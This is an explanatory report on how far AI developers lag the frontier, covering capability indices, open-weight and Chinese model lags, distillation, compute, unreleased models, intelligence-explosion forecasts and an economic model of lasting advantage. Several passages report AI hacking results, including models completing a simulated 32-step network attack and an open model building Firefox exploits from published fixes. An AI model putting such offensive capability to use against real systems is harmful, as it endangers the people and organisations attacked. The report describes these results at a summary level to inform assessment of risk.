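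Epoch AI can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which had the same score in October, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. So a three-point gap, though small, is probably real.

A single release can change these positions a lot. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 when Google released it publicly on October 13. The nine-point difference overstates Google's progress in those six weeks, because Flash models are its smaller and cheaper ones and it had a much stronger model on the way. Anthropic's November lead may have depended just as much on timing. Parekh reported a tie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models later that month, while Raschka still listed Fable 5.2 alone at the top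 of a different index on December 3.

### The gap to the followers

Several groups have measured how far the next developers are behind. Epoch AI compares ECI scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How Far Behind Are Open Models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to pass each score that a closed model had passed. All of these lags, and Raschka's, are measured from past results.

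| Follower | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general skill | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
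| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Chinese models, general skill | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the seven-month and four-month averages describe much the same companies. The averages differ partly because the Chinese one includes 2023 and early 2024. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, which raises the Chinese average. Open-weight models as a whole did better in those years because Meta, an American company, released some of the best ones. Since mid-2024, the lag has been about the same whether one counts all open models or only the Chinese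 ones.

The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the scores by re-estimating them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons, a threshold that favors the follower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

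The difference between public and private benchmark results is more worrying for followers. Open models were nearly twice as far behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public test, intentionally or not, which raises the score more than the underlying skill. Some of the difference may be measurement error, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through other companies' servers, where software faults can lower the scores a little. But Epoch AI also found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its four-month estimate is probably too low.

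AISI's results suggest that followers are further behind on long tasks than on short ones, as one would expect if small errors compound. On short tests of specific hacking skills, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack with many steps, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

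The evidence is mixed on whether open models' lag is shrinking. The gap AISI measures has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first major reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. But *how far behind are open models* found that the gap has grown since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks.

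These results conflict less than they seem to. Cloutier and colleagues timed how long followers took to match the first model of a new kind, using benchmarks they chose for each period. The leader may have released several better models by the time a follower matches that first one. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests have limits. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

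### How OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in three weeks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. Twenty-three days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that the two models were about level.

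AISI's tests included 95 tasks in which a model has to break into a system or take software apart. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, at the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The companies' other recent models scored much lower, at 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

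AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. It estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. A difference of one success in ten attempts doesn't show that either model is better. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

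The match was less complete on other tests. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162. Mythos Preview kept its lead in writing full exploits until later in the year, when GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench. OpenAI caught up in three weeks on a broad set of hacking tasks, but took months to catch up on writing full exploits, where Mythos Preview was most exceptional.

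OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, so it must have been developing the model at the same time rather than in response. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that already knows a rival's methods has to run its own training, which might take three months. AISI thought both models' hacking skill came from general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, any developer making similar general progress could expect to gain similar hacking skills at about the same time.

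Anthropic's forecast was wrong even though few organisations know more about the industry. A leader can measure its own unreleased models but not its rivals', so it may easily overestimate its lead. OpenAI, the follower in this case, also reached more people by putting GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT, with restrictions on its use for hacking. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

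### What closes a gap

A follower without a similar model on the way can still copy the leader, most simply by reading what the leader publishes. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because a follower can then put its effort into a method it knows will work.

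Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, and followers can study open-weight models directly. But leaders can learn in these ways too. OpenAI and Google can read a Chinese company's papers and hire its researchers, and at least in early 2026 they could offer much higher salaries.

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs to copy its skill. It helps a follower much more than a leader, since a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, into smaller models.

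Distillation works better for some skills than for others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. On graduate-level science questions, it scored only 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Larger distilled models came closer to R1 on both. A follower can therefore match a narrow skill with little compute, but matching the leader across all skills takes a large model and a lot of further training by trial and error.

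### What keeps a gap open

Lack of computing power is the main obstacle to catching up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. Most of a developer's research compute goes into experiments, so a company with less of it tests fewer ideas as well as training smaller models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation probably reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage, perhaps several times over, but doesn't eliminate it.

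US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, help keep compute unequal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In April, *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicted that the gap would not narrow much for two or three years, because of the controls and China's difficulty in making its own chips. Its longer-term forecast was less certain, because Chinese companies might smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make better ones. The controls would not widen the gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can all buy or rent the best chips.

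Leaders can also make copying harder. According to the market research firm IDC (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to restrict open-weight releases that involve unauthorised distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Without the government's help, a leader can still limit a model to its own staff and a few chosen customers, so that rivals can't collect the outputs they would need to copy it. But the leader then gives up the revenue from selling access more widely.

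### Unreleased models

Every measured lag is based on models that outsiders can test, but a developer's staff can use a model earlier. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), people inside OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days from the end of its training to that release.

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got Fable 5, a model with about the same ECI score, in June, about three and a half months after staff began using Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues get a similar figure, 114 days, by assuming that training finished in mid-February.

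The best estimate of the gap between internal and public models is three to seven months, and the lower figure comes from the more recent case. But this estimate is based on only two models, both of which the developers chose to describe. Outsiders cannot date a model that a company uses privately and never releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders may find the most advanced unreleased models especially hard to assess.

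Suppose Alder's public models are three months ahead of Birch's. If Alder holds each model back for four months before release and Birch for one, Birch is really six months behind. If Alder waits one month and Birch waits four, they reach each level at the same time. Public scores would be the same in both cases, so they give the right lag only if the two companies hold their models back for equally long.

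The delay may grow as models become more useful for research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while 20% expected a public release. Researchers also mentioned pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's JS Denain said he doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had any specific alarming evidence that outsiders lacked, though he stressed that he didn't have full information.

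### Do diminishing returns shrink the lead?

Some researchers think that the leader's advantage will fade even if it goes on spending far more than everybody else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a model improves with compute. It uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

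L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the compute used in training, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year and that better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit from this, so even the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, which makes its effective compute grow 14-fold. If both start with the same effective compute, C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

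1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

The first term is the meek developer's avoidable loss and the second is the leader's. Both shrink towards zero, so the difference between them has to shrink eventually as well. With the paper's starting values, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the meek developer's | Gap in loss | Meek developer's avoidable loss, as a multiple of the leader's |
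|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then falls, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. Under an older scaling law, in which compute helps less, the gap peaks at about ten years. The conclusion barely depends on the leader's future spending, and the gap would be much the same even if that spending stopped growing after five years.

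The last column shows a different trend. On long chains of steps, how two models compare depends on the ratio of their error rates, not the absolute difference. If, for illustration, a model's error rate per step were proportional to its avoidable loss, then after one year the leader could complete tasks 1.2 times as long as the meek developer could, and after ten years 7.2 times as long. Its advantage on long tasks would keep growing even as the gap in loss shrank toward zero.

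Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasted longer on tasks with more steps. The largest gap was smaller on those tasks, but they attribute this to a limit in their data. No model scored above 80% on the benchmark they used, so their formula could not give a success rate above about 33% on a task with five steps. They expect the gap to shrink less on tasks where models can be more accurate.

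Their follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), explains the convergence by pointing out that loss and benchmark scores are bounded. The leader nears the bound first and then has little room to improve, so the follower can catch up. Time horizons and the ECI have no such bound. On measures like these, a follower can stay the same number of months behind for years without the gap in skill closing.

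*Meek Models* names two further exceptions, and both matter for power. The scaling law describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but developers increasingly train models by trial and error or on data that other models produce, and the paper leaves open whether its result holds for these methods. The result may also fail in contests, where each side looks for situations the other can't handle and a slight edge can decide who wins. Breaking into defended software is such a contest, and Mythos Preview's advantage was far larger there than on ordinary benchmarks.

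The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models (50 cents to a dollar per million tokens) were quickly catching up with the best models on a broad test of knowledge. But they also found that the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing.

Real followers aren't meek in the paper's sense either, since they keep raising their spending. By a rough calculation from the paper's growth rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute needs about ten months to reach the leader's present level if both grow 14-fold a year. The lags of four to seven months in the table above correspond to the leader having only about 2.4 to 4.7 times as much effective compute as the follower. This fits the view in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of the followers' shortage of compute.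 It also implies that a lag of several months could last as long as the leader kept its advantage in compute.

Whether it can do so depends partly on money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the compute for a frontier training run cost about $500 million and projected that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue falls short, companies may cut their spending sharply. Progress would then depend more on algorithms, which rivals can copy more easily than they can buy chips.

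Weaker models do seem to catch up with the leaders on individual tasks. In October, Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding a flaw without one, and the same approach failed on Google's Chrome. Still, such attacks had previously taken a skilled person a lot of time or required special access to a leading model. By October, anyone with the hardware could download a model that could carry them out.

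## Why AI that does AI research could widen a lead

A developer that is three months behind the leader lacks the leader's last three months of progress. At the pace of recent years this is a modest amount, and the follower usually makes it up with its next model or the one after. But developers are now handing much of their research to AI. If this makes progress several times faster, a follower that is still three months behind will be much further behind in capability.

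### The feedback loop

AI models help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. A better model does more of this work and does it faster, so the next model comes sooner or is better. That model then does even more of the work. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software, which here means everything behind AI except the chips, including algorithms, training data, code and working methods. A developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it is finished, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing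 and construction.

Once models can do research as well as human experts, the size of a developer's research workforce will depend mainly on its chips. Using the same method as Epoch AI's count of digital workers, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that expert-level models will need no more computing power to run than today's models do, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all of those chips for research. But even 1% of the low estimate would be 20,000 AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies now employ.

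Other technologies have sped up their own development without setting off runaway progress. Better computer chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could eventually do nearly all the work of improving itself.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. The *returns to research effort*, or r, describes the balance between added effort and increasing difficulty. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

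Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software's quality doubles the research effort. If r is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for discoveries getting harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress gradually fades.

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

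dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is the amount of research labour. λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves. When AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate increases over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that r, or λ divided by β, has to be above 1.

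The table shows the model's results for three values of r, with β set to 1. In each case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 24 months | 9 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.4 years |

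The last row is close to Chan and colleagues' central case, which relies on Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical data. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. About 17 months after AI begins doing all AI research, which has not happened yet, the pace would be ten times today's, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This calculation assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows the work.

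It is far from certain that r is above 1. The 90% ranges for the three subfields were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. The estimates may be too high, because developers' computing power was growing quickly in the same years and some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. They could instead be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which is a rough guide to how much work was done.

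### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

How much a time lag matters depends on how fast software is improving:

ratio of leader's software to follower's = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that pace, a three-month lag is half a doubling, so the leader gets about 1.4 times as much out of the same chips as the follower. If progress becomes ten times faster, efficiency doubles about every 18 days. The same three-month lag is then five doublings, and the leader gets about 32 times as much out of the same chips.

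With a ratio of 32, the leader can run about 32 times as many copies for routine work on the same chips at the same level of skill. If the leader uses the advantage to train better models instead, a ratio of 32 equals about 18 months of the industry's recent growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts that growth at about tenfold a year.

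The follower in this example is still three months behind, just as Kokotajlo's second car stays three seconds behind the first while the distance between them grows. But the result depends on when the follower also speeds up. The table gives the ratio between the two companies' software for three kinds of follower, assuming the leader's progress becomes ten times faster overnight.

| Time since the leader sped up | Follower speeds up the same day | Follower speeds up three months later | Follower never speeds up |
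|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 32 | 720 |

If a follower could rent the model that sped up the leader, it might speed up on the same day. The ratio would then stay at 1.4, and the time lag would shrink from three months to nine days. A follower that has to reach the same level by its own efforts speeds up three months later. The ratio grows to 32 during those three months and then stays there. Only a follower that never speeds up keeps falling further behind.

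The follower can also catch up if the leader runs out of improvements to make. If the leader's software reached its limit after six months, a follower three months behind would reach the same limit after nine, and the leader's 32-fold advantage would disappear. The advantage would then matter only if the leader could use it to gain something lasting before the follower caught up. But the limit may be a long way off. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. That is 20 to 53 doublings, which would take one to nearly three years at ten times the recent pace. They call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

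### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, which r measures; shortages of compute and data; tasks that are hard to automate; and processes that take a long time however clever the researchers are.

A developer with millions of AI researchers may not have enough chips to test all their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones. If AI got better at such predictions, it could test more ideas on the same chips. Nobody has published enough data to settle the question.

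Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same approach suits AI research, where a computer can quickly test whether a change helped. It suits biology less, because experiments are slower and more expensive. A leader might therefore extend its lead quickly in software and mathematics while staying close to its rivals in fields that depend on laboratories.

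Tasks that AI can't do put a ceiling on the benefit from the tasks it can do. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about five times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once the company's staff were producing much more code. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research, if fast enough, leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They acknowledge that there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult.

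Training is the clearest example of a slow process, since a large run can take three months or more. Further training of a finished model is quicker, but it's unclear how much it can improve the model. In the simple model with r above 1, progress becomes infinitely fast at a definite date. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that this can't happen unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential if the loop time doesn't shrink this way, so slow training runs rule out only the most extreme forecasts.

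### How large the speed-up could be

Davidson and Houlden's model includes an initial jump in speed and a ceiling on software, both of which Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out. The model begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and r falls as software approaches its ceiling. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

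| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The years in the first column measure combined progress in software and compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each supplied about half of recent progress, so software alone would need six years' worth of progress to produce three years of total progress.

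They hold compute constant, which makes the results too cautious, because developers would almost certainly keep adding chips. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new models, check their safety or consider legal risks, which makes the results too bold. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. Their work and Chan and colleagues' paper are not independent, because Davidson co-wrote both.

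The initial jump in the pace of progress could widen a lead even if r is below 1. At eight times the recent pace, a three-month lag amounts to four doublings, or a 16-fold gap. If r is low, progress then slows and the gap shrinks, but the leader could still be far ahead for a while, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Software alone, or new chips too

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that who would control an intelligence explosion depends on what AI has to improve to keep progress accelerating.

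| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would have control |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy companies |

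The percentages are rough and leave aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, the leader can accelerate with the chips and algorithms it already has. A single company could then pull far ahead without waiting for anyone else. If the leader also needs better chips, it depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Introducing a new technology in existing chip factories and producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. During that time, the suppliers can bargain with the leader and sell the same chips to its rivals. Forethought considers a software-only explosion, which most favours a single company, the least likely kind.

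Even then, the favoured company might not have the best model. In the earlier example, Birch was three points behind Alder but could run four times as many copies of its model. Unless each copy of Alder's model is worth more than four of Birch's as a researcher, Birch has the more productive research workforce. It also has more chips for experiments. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, the cloud companies that own those chips would have some control over a software explosion too.

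### What the developers have measured

Anthropic has published a lot of data on how much AI speeds up its own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

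These figures describe AI helping people, but Anthropic also estimates how much of the work AI leads. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Claude remains weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a next step, without showing them what happened next. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model released five months earlier. But this selection favored the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, they did better only about 20% of the time.

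None of this directly shows that Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks at the company investigating that question and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

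The doubling is an uncertain estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

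If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
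2. Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the company has no extra chips for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's calculation. Cotra presents the calculation as a sign of how much AI is already doing, but it also shows how strongly compute limits the benefit, since a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the overall pace. If software is improving two to three times as fast as before, a three-month lag now corresponds to a ratio of between 2 and 2.8. That is up from 1.4 at the old pace, but far below the 32 that a tenfold faster pace would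 produce.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although its chief later called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Google had already told METR that it used AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, so widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily make a developer's models improve faster. If Anthropic has accelerated and Google has not, the gap between them should be growing. Public scores still put the two companies within a few months of each other in the autumn, but a year may be too short for a doubled pace to produce a clear lead, and Anthropic's best models may not be public.

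### Can a follower keep up?

According to the lag calculation, the gap grows from when the leader accelerates until the follower does, and it keeps growing only if the follower never accelerates. This is a weaker claim than the strongest version of the argument, in which whoever is ahead when AI takes over AI research stays ahead for good.

A follower could accelerate by using the leader's own model. Suppose that Alder's model builds a better one, which then builds an even better one. Birch could buy access to the newest model and use it to build the next, without paying to develop the ones in between. It would get the benefits of Alder's expensive research for the price of a subscription.

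But Alder could keep its best model for internal use and sell customers only weaker models, or products that do only one kind of task. It could also limit how much each customer can use, which would hurt Birch badly because a large AI research workforce needs an enormous amount of computing power. These restrictions would not protect Alder if somebody stole the model.

Alder could also release every model after one month. Birch's AI researchers would then be one month behind Alder's instead of three. At ten times the recent pace, the ratio would be about 3 instead of 32. The timing of the leader's releases could therefore matter more than the size of its original lead.

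Some evidence suggests that leaders would choose secrecy. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Automating research might also slow the spread of ideas, since a rival can hire away a human researcher but not a model.

A more basic objection is that the feedback loop may be too weak for any of this to happen. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that maintaining the current pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

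Naam published his case in September 2026, when he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding in November weakens that part, but the rest could still be right, because AI can double the pace of research once without being able to double it again. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI might not even be able to hold the new pace. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Cotra is more alarmed and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

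These forecasts differ mainly on whether AI labour can keep making up for discoveries getting harder when the number of chips stays fixed. No developer has published the data needed to answer this, such as how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. If Naam is right, progress will still depend on chips and money, and a leader will have to keep outspending its rivals to stay ahead.

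## When economic feedback makes a lead permanent

A leader can keep outspending its rivals for as long as its lead brings in enough money to fund the spending. Better models attract more customers, whose money funds better models, and this loop could run even if AI never did any research. The RAND economist Sytsma has modelled how strong the loop would have to be to give the leader a *decisive economic advantage*, from which the follower cannot recover.

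The term describes which way a gap is moving, whatever its size. A leader with only 5% more income than its rival has the advantage if the gap is growing and the rival can't stop it in time, while a leader with twice its rival's income doesn't have it if the gap is closing. Sytsma doesn't treat the advantage as strictly permanent, because a large shock or a change in the underlying conditions could still end it.

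### A leader and a follower

The model has two economies, in a world where AI can do any work that people do. Three gaps separate them:

- T, the technology gap: how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- D, the deployment gap: how much labour each economy has per person once AI labour is counted.
- H, the hardware gap: the chips, data centres and power that each economy has for running AI.

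Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the income gap, Y, is the sum of the technology gap, T, and the labour gap, D. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the labour has six times the income. If investment responds slowly, about 70% of the logarithmic income gap appears at once, and the rest appears as the leader accumulates capital.

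With the letters changed to initials, Sytsma's three equations are:

dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The left side of each equation is how fast that gap is growing. The table defines the symbols and gives the range of values Sytsma tried for each.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
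| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much extra deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Adoption: how much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
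| τ | Bottleneck: how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

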